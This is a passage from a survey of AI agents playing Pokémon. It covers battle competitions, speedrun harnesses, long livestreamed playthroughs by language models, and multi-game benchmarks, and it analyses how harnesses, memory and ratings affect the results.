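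*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar limit in doubles, the official tournament format, where each side has two Pokémon on the field. Its agents could beat a professional player when trained and tested with a single team, but even the best method struggled as the number of teams grew.

Search can also help agents trained specifically for Pokémon. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) combines a network trained for doubles with a search for a mixed strategy, which picks at random from a set of actions. Both players move at once, so an opponent can exploit a player who always makes the same choice in a given position. A shallow search with a simple scoring rule beat the trained network on its own. With the full search, the agent won 59% of 150 best-of-three sets against people and briefly entered the format's top 500.

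Ratings from different formats are not comparable, so these results don't show whether the specialists are stronger than PokéChamp. Metamon's developers did not test it against PokéChamp, because PokéChamp's search would have needed substantial changes to work in the older generations.

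## The PokéAgent Challenge: one yardstick for battles and speedruns

By 2025, several projects had language models playing Pokémon, but each used its own harness and measure of progress. The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, gave all entrants the same tests between July and December 2025. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, report that more than 100 teams took part. One track was two-player battles, and the other was a race through the opening of the adventure game Pokémon Emerald. The organizers included the developers of PokéChamp and Metamon, whose agents served as opponents but could not win prizes.

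### The battle server

The organizers ran their own copy of Pokémon Showdown so that programs would not disturb human players. Entrants could compete under first-generation rules, ninth-generation rules, or both, and they chose their own Pokémon. Experienced players regularly use about 45 Pokémon in the first-generation format and about 117 in the ninth, so agents face more varied teams in the ninth.

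The normal timer allowed 60 to 90 seconds a turn, which was too short for many language models. Agents using these models often ran low on time and switched to a simpler method, or ran out and lost. After the competition, the organizers added an extended timer with nearly unlimited thinking time and a separate leaderboard. The competition results for language models therefore reflect speed as well as judgment.

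### GXE and the full-history rating

Showdown calculates GXE, the estimated chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent, from a Glicko-1 rating, a variant of Elo that also records how uncertain each rating is. If *R* is the rating and *RD* its uncertainty, then

GXE = 1 / (1 + 10^((1500 − R) / (400 · √(1 + 0.00001007 · (RD² + 130²)))))

The formula assumes that opponents' ratings average 1500, with a spread of 130. In one snapshot of Pokémon Showdown's ninth-generation human ladder, the top player had a rating of 1917 ± 28, which gives a GXE of 90.1%. Eleven of the other 13 players listed had a GXE between 83% and 89%. Metamon's best agent in early 2026 had a GXE of 71% against people in this format and 82% in the first generation, so it was strong but not superhuman.

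GXE depends on the pool of opponents. An agent with a GXE of 70% against other language models may be much weaker than a person with a GXE of 70% on the human ladder.

The organizers' main measure was the full-history rating, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to all of an agent's battles at once. Elo gives recent results more weight, which suits people because they improve with practice. A submitted agent stays the same, so its early and late battles are equally good evidence of its strength. The software also refits the model to many random resamples of the battles to estimate how much each rating varies.

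Across 1.6 million battles, the rating methods agreed on the top three agents but often disagreed from fourth place down. The PokéAgent Challenge organizers had planned to qualify the top eight teams by Elo, but instead took the top two by Elo and the next six by the full-history rating, which required at least 250 battles. Elo gave teams a chance to recover late, and 250 battles could be expensive for some methods.

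### Reinforcement learning and search win the battles

No language-model agent qualified for the final tournaments. Teams that had continued training Metamon's public agents took 13 of the 16 places. The search program FoulPlay took two, and an independently trained network took one.

Each match was the best of 99 battles, so luck mattered less than it would in a single battle. An agent with a 55% chance of winning each battle wins such a match about 84% of the time.

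PA-Agent won the first-generation final 50–28. Its developers trained a Metamon network over six rounds, gradually reducing the share of human battles in the training data from 100% to 10% so that the network would copy fewer human mistakes. They also tested possible teams against more than 50 line-ups and kept those that won over 60% of their battles.

FoulPlay won the ninth-generation final 50–14 without a language model or a trained network. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible future turns and spends most of its time on the promising branches. An attack can have 32 damage outcomes, counting random variation and critical hits, and FoulPlay groups them mainly by whether they knock out the target. This lets it search ten or more turns ahead on promising branches, whereas its earlier version examined every branch and reached only about five.

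FoulPlay also infers the opponent's hidden choices from the game's rules. For example, certain items prevent a Pokémon from using certain moves, so each move the opponent uses eliminates some items. Its search, unlike PokéChamp's, makes no slow calls to a language model.

### Language models on the extended timer

When given more time, the best models far outperformed the weaker ones. The table shows GXE for selected models in the ninth-generation format, measured only against other language models. The number of battles is estimated by dividing each model's total cost by its cost per battle.

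| Model | GXE | Tokens written per turn | Cost per battle | Battles, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 54 | $0.07 | 134 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 4,270 | $1.25 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 137 | $0.34 | 216 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52% | 6,218 | $0.12 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42% | 4,510 | $0.21 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 40% | 8 | $0.01 | 180 |

Models that wrote longer answers did not reliably play better. Kimi K2.5 wrote about as much as GPT-5.2 and did far worse. But the scores for Kimi and MiniMax are very rough, because a plain win rate from 18 battles is uncertain by about 23 percentage points either way, and one from 11 battles by about 30.

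The harness also made a large difference. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, had a GXE of 13% in the organizers' standard harness and 42% in PokéChamp's. Karten and colleagues elsewhere give 29% and 53% for the same comparison, perhaps because the pool of opponents had changed, but the gap exceeds 20 points in both cases.

These ratings do not show how much the extra time narrowed the gap between language models and specialists, because the specialists were not in the same pool.

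### Is battling unrelated to other benchmarks?

Karten and colleagues also claim that battling is "nearly orthogonal" to standard language-model benchmarks, meaning that scores on one barely predict scores on the other. In BenchPress, a table of 83 models' scores on 49 benchmarks, two underlying numbers per model explain about 91% of the variation. Among the 16 of these models that also had a GXE, the same two numbers explained only 27% of the variation in GXE.

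They also calculated Spearman's rank correlation between GXE and each benchmark. If *d* is the difference between a model's positions in two rankings of *n* models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The highest correlation with any benchmark was 0.77, and the average size of the 49 correlations was 0.45.

These values are too high to count as "nearly orthogonal". Two unrelated rankings of 16 models would have a correlation of about 0.21 on average, ignoring the sign. But 16 models are too few to show how strong the relationship is. A correlation of 0.45 would occur by chance about one time in twelve, and the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. Averaging over 49 benchmarks helps little, since they mostly measure the same things.

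Other features of the test probably made the relationship look weaker than it is. Some ratings came from few battles, and the resulting random error lowers their correlation with benchmark scores. The models also worked under different conditions. Qwen3.5 Plus gave answers of about eight tokens, while GPT-5.2 wrote thousands. The evidence supports the weaker claim that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to how well a model battles. A stronger test would give every model several hundred battles and the same opportunity to reason.

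### A race with the clock running

The speedrunning track ends when the player defeats Roxanne, the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald. A gym leader is a strong trainer who awards a badge needed to progress. The organizers divided the route into 15 milestones, such as choosing a first Pokémon, crossing Petalburg Woods and entering the gym.

The agent receives the screen image and some facts about its own team, including species, levels and health, but not the state of puzzles, moving obstacles, items or moves. The game keeps running while the agent thinks, so slow replies lengthen the run. The organizers ranked agents by milestones reached, then by time, and broke ties by number of actions.

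The fastest human player the organizers recruited needed 18 minutes, and average players needed 1 hour 22 minutes.

### Five dimensions of a harness

Karten and colleagues describe each system along five dimensions to separate the model's contribution from that of its harness. The table applies them to the organizers' own harness, PokéAgent, and to Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three general coding agents that the organizers connected to the game.

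| Dimension | What it covers | PokéAgent | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| State representation | What the agent receives about the game | Screen, map, team and bag | The same |
| Tools | What it can call on | Route finder, memory, progress summary, reflection | Game state, buttons, route finder |
| Memory | What it keeps between steps | Knowledge base and recent actions | Only the model's current context |
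| Feedback | How it learns whether play is going well | Separate agents that review play and check goals | Only the results of its actions |
| Fine-tuning | Training on the game | None | None |

Both harnesses can run the same model, so a gap between them must come from the tools, memory or feedback. The coding agents did much worse. They lost track of what they had completed and made wrong assumptions about where they were in the game. PokéAgent addresses this problem with a separate agent that checks whether the main agent has reached a goal before the main agent moves on.

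Comparing models requires a fixed harness. In PokéAgent, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Even with the same harness, these times depend on both judgment and reply speed, because the clock ran while the models replied. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model but used more actions than Gemini 3 Pro.

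The PokéAgent Challenge ranked speedrunning teams by their raw results, so its final ranking compares whole systems. The rules still mention an adjusted score, but the organizers dropped it after feedback from participants. An adjusted score would have needed an agreed way to weigh, say, a route finder against a memory store, which the five dimensions do not supply. The organizers used the dimensions only for separate judges' awards.

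### The speedrun results

Of the 22 teams that submitted valid runs, six reached all 15 milestones. The table shows four of them and the two human times.

| Player | Method | Time (h:mm:ss) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest human | – | about 0:18:00 | – |
| Heatz | Network trained from scripts that a language model wrote | 0:40:13 | 1,608 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1:14:43 | – |
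| Average human | – | 1:22:05 | – |
| Anthonys | Language model with a route finder | 1:29:17 | – |
| Deepest | Language model with a guidebook and tools | 2:04:29 | 649 |

Anthonys was the fastest agent that used a language model to make decisions during the run, finishing only seven minutes behind the average human. Its developer divided the route into seven phases, each with its own prompt, and used an ordinary search algorithm for pathfinding.

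Deepest came fifth but used the fewest steps, 649. It took about 11.5 seconds per step, compared with 1.5 for Heatz. The step counts are hard to compare because the organizers counted each reply as one step, however many buttons it pressed. At Heatz's pace, 649 steps would take only 16 minutes, less than the fastest human needed, so Deepest must have done more in each step, for example by following a whole route from its path tool.

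Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it no hidden map data. The team supplied a guidebook that contained advice for each milestone, such as choosing the water-type Mudkip to beat Roxanne's rock-types, and pictures of buildings that were hard to recognize. With the guidebook, the model had less need to rely on its own knowledge of the game, which could be wrong.

When the organizers let their agent search Pokémon wikis, it sometimes played worse, because it found contradictory information or applied advice meant for another version of the game. They removed wiki access from their baselines. A hand-written guide for one route in one game avoids this problem but doesn't help anywhere else.

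### Scripted Policy Distillation

Junik Bae, who entered as Heatz, called the winning method Scripted Policy Distillation. It has three stages, all before the race.

First, a language model splits the route into small goals and writes a function for each one that returns true when the character has reached it. These functions do the same job as Voyager's critic, but because they are fixed code, they always return the same result for the same game state.

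The language model then writes a script to reach each goal. The script can query a small vision model, Qwen3-VL-8B, about the screen. If the script fails or runs out of time, the language model reads a short log and revises the script or the goal. The language model chooses what the script records in the log, so it does not have to read thousands of frames.

In the last stage, a neural network learns to imitate the scripts and then improves through reinforcement learning. The rules required the final action to come from a neural network, so scripts alone could not have entered. The training algorithm, DQN, trains the network to estimate how much reward each button will lead to. Bae gave the network successful script runs to learn from and let the scripts choose 10% of the actions at first, a share that fell gradually to zero. A network that started by pressing random buttons would rarely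 reach a goal, so it would have little to learn from.

The trained network found shorter routes, skipped unnecessary battles and moved through menus faster than the scripts. Bae did not report how long the scripts alone would have taken, so it is unclear how much training improved the winning time.

As in Huang and Xiao's StarCraft II experiments, the language model did its work before play began, and it made none of the decisions during the run. The result shows that it could break a long task into steps and write useful code for them. The Hamburg team used no language model and trained several small networks for different parts of the route. It trained them with rewards alone, because penalties made the agent so cautious that it stopped progressing.

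### What models could do without a harness

Karten and colleagues report that models without a harness completed effectively none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. *ASH*, a paper on an agent that learns from internet videos, reports a similar failure for general-purpose Qwen models in Emerald.

Karten and colleagues conclude that a harness is a prerequisite for any progress, but stronger models soon needed much less support. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with only the screen, a text map of the visible area, the buttons and a general prompt. In 24-hour runs, it reached 98% of a longer list of 31 milestones that ends at the third gym. The text map still mattered because the model didn't have to work out from the image which tiles it could walk on.

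### Four ways of getting stuck

Karten and colleagues link four kinds of failure to particular families of models.

Claude models acted on false information for long periods once it entered their context. *Continual Harness* describes a related case with a Gemini agent in a modified version of Pokémon Yellow. The agent wrote a tool to choose a destination on a menu, then a note telling itself to trust the tool. It called the tool in a format the harness did not accept and stayed stuck for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours. The note probably made the agent slower to suspect the tool.

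Gemini models showed **goal oscillation**, switching back and forth between conflicting goals. For example, an agent with an injured team might turn back to heal, decide halfway that the gym is more urgent, and then notice the injuries again.

GPT models showed excessive commitment, keeping to poor plans for hours or days. Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly held on to false assumptions in a lighthouse in Pokémon Crystal and took 16,403 turns to get the badge. In the same harness, Gemini 3 Pro also avoided the pits in the floor at first, but it stepped into one after its safer ideas failed, and got through.

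Qwen models fell into paralysis, repeating calculations until they ran out of time. By turn 4 of a streamed battle against Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B was repeatedly recalculating type matchups and exact damage. On turn 2, Gemma had briefly noted that raising its special attack would help, and had raised it.

The evidence linking these failures to model families is weak. The examples of corrupted memory and excessive commitment come from Gemini agents, but Karten and colleagues do not report how often each failure occurred. The models that played the long adventures also used different harnesses, which could have caused some of the differences. Paralysis depends on the time limit, since GPT-5.2 wrote thousands of tokens per turn on the extended timer and was among the best players.

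### Letting the agent repair its own harness

In *Continual Harness*, the agent starts with the minimal set-up and improves it during play. At regular intervals, the same model acts as a "Refiner", which checks the record of recent play for walking in circles, failed tool calls and stalled goals, then edits the agent's prompt, memory, skills and specialized helpers. The game then continues from the same point. Unlike Voyager, which only added programs to its library, the Refiner can also repair or delete what is already there.

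As a result, the agent's routes soon improved from nearly 50% worse than the best possible ones to less than 10% worse.

The table shows the median share of the 31 milestones reached and the cost of the model calls, with at least three runs per setting. The self-refining agent with Flash started from a harness built in an earlier run. The other two rows cover agents that started from scratch and, for Flash-Lite, also agents that did not.

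| Model | Minimal harness | Self-refining harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% for a similar cost or more |

The strongest model's benefit was a 40% saving, since a difference of two percentage points is less than one milestone. The weakest model did worse, presumably because it could not diagnose its own mistakes well enough to write useful corrections. This limits the method, because weak models need the most help.

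A Princeton thesis on the same benchmark, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), reports that harnesses built this way matched the hand-made one up to about 80% of the milestones. Harnesses carried over from an earlier run and then frozen did worse in the harder parts.

The Refiner can also write false beliefs into memory. Karten (2026), in a blog post also titled *Continual Harness*, describes a later version that gives each memory a confidence score, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for something the agent has confirmed repeatedly. The score is meant to keep weakly supported claims from dominating later decisions.

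*Continual Harness* also changed the measure to count every button press. A reply that presses three buttons counts as three, which removes the problem with Deepest's steps. But the game advances by a fixed 120 frames, about two seconds, after each decision, so thinking time no longer counts, and an agent could score very well while being too slow for the original race.

Newer models are still far from human speed in a similar race. In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) had models play Pokémon Blue from screenshots up to the first badge. The fastest model, Claude Opus 5, needed 160,021 frames of game time, about four times the human record of about 40,435. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474 and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140. Heatz's trained network took a little over twice as long as the fastest human in Emerald, but the games and harnesses differ too much to rank the agents by these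 ratios.

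## Claude, Gemini and GPT playing whole Pokémon games

The battles and speedruns of the PokéAgent Challenge lasted minutes or hours, but a language model takes days or months to play through a whole Pokémon game. Since early 2025, developers have streamed several attempts live on Twitch. These streams are the longest public record of language-model agents, but they are not controlled experiments. A model usually plays a game once, and developers change the harness between models and sometimes during a run. Most accounts of the failures come from viewers.

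Nobody has run all the models on a whole game in the same harness, mainly because of the time and cost. *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous developer's account of a shorter trial, gives a price of about $30 for 2,000 steps, where a step is one model reply. At that rate, the 106,505 steps of Gemini's first complete run would have cost about $1,600.

### Who finished which game

Anthropic presented Pokémon Red as a test when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran the stream of its play. The model's first trip through Mt. Moon, an early cave, took 69 hours. Later that spring it returned to the cave, where it repeatedly got stuck and dug its way out to the entrance, over 100 times according to *Research Notes*. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that the next four Claude models reached the same part of the story faster but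 got no further.

Joel Zhang's stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue began on March 28, 2025, and the model finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours. Zhang was still building the harness during that run. A second run with the finished harness began on May 22 and took 406.5 hours, half as long. The model version also changed between the runs, so the harness may not be the only reason the second was faster.

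| Finished | Model | Game | Set-up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Harness still changing | 813 hours |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Finished harness | 406.5 hours |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | – | – |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Fairly small harness | 108 hours |
| About March 2026 | Gemini | Blue | No ready-made map or route finder | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Notes, zoom, stored screenshots | – |
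| By June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots only | – |
| September 2026 | JEV | Red | List of options, advice from Claude Opus 5 | Under a week |

A dash means there is no figure or description to compare. GPT-5.1 took 108 hours to play Crystal, which is longer and more complex than Red. That is only about three times as long as a person needs for Crystal.

JEV, the fast model in JEV-Star, does not write text, so its win is a different kind of result. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 coached JEV when it got stuck. Some of the reasoning behind the win therefore still came from a language model.

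### What the harnesses supplied

The two best-documented harnesses gave their models very different help.

| Part | Gemini's harness in 2025 | Claude's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Text map of every explored tile | Current screen only |
| Tile labels | Type of each tile, such as water or a tree the player can cut | Color overlay showing where the character can walk |
| Route finding | Second Gemini plans routes across the explored map | Tool that walks to a chosen tile on the screen |
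| Boulder puzzles | Second Gemini that knows the puzzle's rules | No special help |
| Critic | Second Gemini, every 25 turns | Second Claude, removed before Opus 4.7 |
| Notes | Automatic summaries and a list of goals | Files that the model writes and rereads |
| Zoom and stored screenshots | None | Added for Opus 4.7 |

The route finders differed most. Claude's tool could only reach tiles on the screen, so Claude still had to choose the overall direction itself. Gemini's tool could cross a whole maze, usually finding paths of up to 50 actions and in extreme cases 150. Zhang added it in April 2025, while Gemini was stuck in a maze, and the model then got through. The tool worked less well with a smaller model. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simpler paths.

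Zhang added the boulder helper after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road, the last cave, and was making slow progress on the others. The effect of this kind of help is hard to separate from the model's own ability, although Gemini wrote most of the instructions for both helpers.

*Research Notes* describes a trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in nearly the same harness. All three were very poor at interpreting the screen. In the opening room, they usually headed for the bed or a plant, kept misidentifying it as the stairs, and wandered for 50 to 70 actions. The developer was not convinced that Gemini was better than Claude under equal conditions, which suggests that much of Gemini's early lead on the streams came from its harness.

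The developer also added a critic, which helped more often than it hurt. But because the critic read the same record as the main model, it sometimes repeated that model's false claims as advice.

### Why step counts don't compare

As in the speedruns, a single step on the streams can hold many button presses. Hershey's harness let Opus 4.7 queue longer sequences than earlier Claude models could, so Opus 4.7's step count is lower than it would have been under the old rules. One viewer suspected that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. Models also differ in how many presses they use under the same limit. The harness in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* calls for one to five presses at a time. Fable 5 averaged 3.3, Opus 4.8 never went above three, and a smaller Qwen model pressed a single button 60% of the time.

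The hours a run takes depend on both the number of decisions and how quickly the model replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent about 27 seconds per step in its first run, and GPT-5.1 about 41. Fujinuma and colleagues avoid this problem by counting frames of game time instead. Their measure also distinguishes between the three models that got the first badge in Pokémon Blue, which would tie under a pass-or-fail score.

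### Silph Co.: a key on the floor

Silph Co. is an eleven-floor office tower with locked doors that open with a Card Key. The key lies on the floor and is drawn as a ball, like most items in the game. Claude Opus 4.5 took about 29,000 steps to reach the building and just over 50,000 more to get through it.

Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless. It often missed them, although the harness marked people and items with a small text label. When it noticed the Card Key, it often mistook the key for an unimportant person and ignored it. It spent weeks searching the same floors again because it could not keep track of such a large building.

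Opus 4.5 misperceived the ball as a person and, because of poor memory, searched the same floors again. Its most serious error was probably the strategic one of ruling out the kind of object it was looking for, because even a perfect record of the floors would not then have led it to the key. Neither the harness nor the notes ended the search. Opus 4.5 picked up the key on one of its many trips, and viewers could not explain why.

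Earlier in the same run, Opus 4.5 got stuck in a similar way and recovered after switching tasks. The way into a gym was blocked by a small tree that the player has to cut down. Opus 4.5 walked around the building for about four days, or 8,000 steps, and at one point tried to cut through the roof. It then gave up and worked on other parts of the game for over 13,000 steps. When it came back, it found the tree almost immediately. The model and the harness had not changed, so it probably succeeded because it had stopped looking for an open path.

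### The Cinnabar Mansion: how a false note lasts

The gym on Cinnabar Island stays locked until the player finds the Secret Key in a ruined mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others. Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in the mansion, more than Gemini needed for its whole first run. Opus 4.5 could not connect its switch presses with the barriers that moved, and it kept writing its mistakes into its notes.

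Careless notes cause particular trouble in the mansion because every switch flips the same set of barriers, giving the building two arrangements. Suppose the agent notes that a certain door is open, which is true in only one arrangement. After another press, it finds the door shut and concludes that the door must need a different switch. If it writes that down too, it will make its next plan and interpret what it sees using two false beliefs. A reliable note would have to record which arrangement the building was in, and the agent would need to notice every press.

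*Research Notes* lists several simpler examples of the same pattern from runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It marked a house as explored without having seen the back half, which contained the exit it needed, and then searched elsewhere for days. It also had instructions to walk "up the gangplank" of a ship, so it wrote a note to press up, but the way onto the ship was down.

A model that recalls its own earlier text better can play worse. The same developer found that o3 recalled its earlier statements best of the three models but was the least likely to abandon them. It once treated the wrong place as a Pokémon Center for 800 actions, which cost about $100. Claude 3.7 made similar mistakes but was more likely to identify an earlier claim as nonsense.

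Developers have tried to make models doubt their notes. In an early test for *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" and trusted this note for more than 1,800 turns, although the screen should have shown that it was wrong. The developer then added a rule telling the model to treat its notes as past guesses and test them again. Fable 5 later played well with this rule, but it is a much stronger model, so its run is weak evidence that the rule works.

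Good notes helped Opus 4.5 in the Safari Zone, a park that viewers had expected to stop it. It got through in about 8,000 steps by searching systematically and writing down what it found. It left behind an item it later needed to push boulders, but it used its notes to get back there quickly. In the mansion, it eventually found the Secret Key, apparently by chance.

### Victory Road: seeing a switch without recognizing it

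In the Victory Road cave, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. Opus 4.5 reached the cave but did not recognize the switches. Opus 4.6 replaced it in early 2026, started a new game and got to the cave in only about 30,000 steps. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles had too many possible positions for this, and Opus 4.6 stayed in the cave for months.

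Viewers disagree about whether Opus 4.6 could see the switch. Some think it was effectively blind to it. Another reports that it often noticed an odd-looking tile and considered that it might be a switch, but usually dismissed it as an item or a decoration. On this account the main error was one of strategy, because a person looking for somewhere to put a boulder would try the one odd tile first. Opus 4.6 also managed its memory badly. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files.

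The failure ended with a new model, Opus 4.7. Hershey had added the zoom tool and the stored screenshots for it, but it could recognize the switches without zooming in. Its better reading of images seems to have mattered more than the new tools. Weak reasoning still slowed it down. In one puzzle, it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left, even though its notes and screenshots both showed a switch in that direction.

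Luck may have helped too. Earlier Claude models often used the move Dig to leave a cave when they were stuck, which reset the puzzles, but Opus 4.7 had thrown away the item that teaches this move. It was also quick to leave a difficult place and try another, which helped it escape dead ends but took extra time. It once left a dark tunnel to get a move that lights it up, although the harness already marked the tiles it could walk on.

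### Panic and repetition in Gemini's runs

Gemini had less trouble seeing the game because its harness described the explored tiles in text. But when its Pokémon were low on health, its written reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape, and its play became visibly worse. Google's report calls this "panic" and notes that the model sometimes stopped using its route finder when it happened. The evidence comes from watching the stream, and the word describes a pattern in the model's text and play, much like GPT-4's panic switching in PokéLLMon.

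Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts over a million tokens, but once the record of the game grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal. If it is right, a larger context window does not remove the need for summaries, even though a false summary can do lasting damage.

Gemini could stick to a plan over shorter stretches. After losing to Misty, a gym leader who uses Water-type Pokémon, it spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon with a type advantage over hers. It raised them by about 25 levels in total and won the rematch.

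### Memorized walkthroughs

Pokémon Red and Blue are among the best-documented games on the internet, and the models learned a good deal about them from training text. This helped Gemini in its first run, when it remembered that the player has to cut down a tree on the east side of Cerulean City to get out. Claude 3.7 had trouble telling such trees from ordinary ones. Claude models also recall the order of the story and roughly where important items are, but they seem to know little about how to solve particular puzzles, which is where they lost most of their time.

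The replication of Fable 5's run shows how detailed a model's memory of Pokémon can be. The developer used a Chinese version of FireRed, a remake of Red, and told the model in capital letters not to rely on that memory. Yet 141 turns before the game mentioned "Oak's Parcel", Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it should collect the item. It treated what it remembered as a prediction and checked it against the screen.

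The developer then tried the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese. After 763 turns and several restarts, Fable 5 had not crossed Route 29, near the start of the game. In FireRed, it had crossed the first road in both directions and delivered the parcel by turn 278. The developer concluded that the model plays well where it remembers the game in detail. That is plausible, but the developer ran only one session of each game, and the ledges on Route 29 may be harder to get around. GPT-5.1 had already finished Crystal, though with more help from its harness.

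A model's memory of one version of a game can mislead it in another. Gemini, for example, searched Pokémon Blue for the TEA, an item that exists only in the remakes. The instructions for the second run told Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game, which plausibly reduced such errors, according to Google's report. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 similarly walked past the Pokémon Center, where the player heals the team, because it mistook the building for the shop. The Center there has a blue roof in the colored version of Red used for the streams, but in later Pokémon games shops have blue roofs and Centers have red ones. One of its stored screenshots later helped Opus 4.7 see the mistake.

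For these reasons, finishing Red or Blue is good evidence that a model can pursue a long goal, but weaker evidence that it could explore an unfamiliar world. A version with a changed map would test exploration better, because the remembered route would be wrong.

### How much harness a model still needs

The wins of 2026 mostly show that models need a smaller harness than before, so they don't clearly contradict the conclusion of Karten and colleagues that models make no progress without one. In the run of about March 2026, Gemini had no ready-made map, route finder or boulder helper, but it could write Python programs to find routes, which replaced some of the missing tools. Opus 4.7 still had its notes and the marked tiles.

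Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed an overlay to make sense of the screen.

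Even Fable 5 must have had some way of keeping notes or summaries, since a complete playthrough is far too long for a model to read at once, but Anthropic did not publish the details. The replication used a page of notes that the model wrote itself and a summary every 20 turns. Karten and colleagues' conclusion is therefore out of date for maps, route finders and critics, at least for the strongest models, but still holds for memory. Their test was also a race against the clock, and Anthropic has not published how long Fable 5 took.

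The replication reached the first of eight badges in 1,785 turns, for $65.40. Its developer estimated that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a low four-figure sum, but the figures in the post suggest higher totals. The game's clock advanced about 19 minutes in 2,000 turns, and a person needs around 25 hours to finish. At that pace, 25 hours of game time would take the model about 158,000 turns and cost about $5,800.

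The game almost certainly waited for each of the model's replies, although the developer said it never paused. The instructions told the model that the game advances only when it acts, and the session's length of 6 hours and 45 minutes also casts doubt on the developer's statement. This run therefore does not show that Fable 5 could play from screenshots in real time.

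## Benchmarks across many games, paused and against a live clock

Benchmarks that cover many games can keep constant the things that differed between the long Pokémon runs, such as the harness. Their designers also have to decide whether the game pauses while the model generates its response, and that decision can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Which aids helped which models

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 12 popular video games, including Minecraft, StarCraft II, Pokémon Red and Street Fighter III. Software reads the state of each game and gives it to the model as text. To measure the effect of agent design, the researchers ran GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B with four designs. The simplest asks the model directly for an action. The reflection design first has the model criticize its previous action, the planning design first has it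 set a subtask, and the last design does both.

The table shows GPT-4o's scores in five of the games, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Game | Direct answer | Reflection | Planning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stardew Valley (farming) | 34.5 | 15.6 | 54.9 | 81.4 |
| Ace Attorney (courtroom drama) | 49.9 | 85.3 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| Minecraft | 0 | 50 | 13 | 50 |
| StarCraft II | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
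| Darkest Dungeon (role-playing) | 93.4 | 85.2 | 82.0 | 91.6 |

No design was best in every case. Across all 12 games, GPT-4o had its best average rank with both aids. Llama did best with reflection alone, and Park and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts needed for both aids confuse small models. But Llama scored zero in five games with every design. Fine-tuning it on records of stronger models' games helped more. Its score in Street Fighter III rose from 12 to 40, largely because it produced valid actions more often, though it still won no games in StarCraft II.

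The StarCraft II scores are very rough. The published spreads are consistent with four games per setting, so the difference between 50% and 100% is two wins. In the main comparison, GPT-4o won all four games and the newer GPT-5 won one, a difference that could be due to chance.

For the main comparison, the researchers gave every model the design that had worked best for GPT-4o in each game. This makes the conditions equal, but it favors models that respond to aids as GPT-4o does. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average rank, 3.5, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 tied at 3.6. Average ranks don't show how well the models played in absolute terms. In Super Mario, the best model covered 38% of the level, while three human novices all finished it.

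Screenshots mostly hurt performance. In five games where the text contained only what a player could see, all five models tested with images had a worse average rank with screenshots alone than with text alone. GPT-4o's score in Stardew Valley fell from 81.4 to zero. Adding screenshots to the text had mixed effects. It doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in Street Fighter III, to 33.3, but cut GPT-4o's in Ace Attorney from 85.3 to 53.5. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Claude Fable 5 has since finished a whole Pokémon game from screenshots, so the finding about images is probably out of date.

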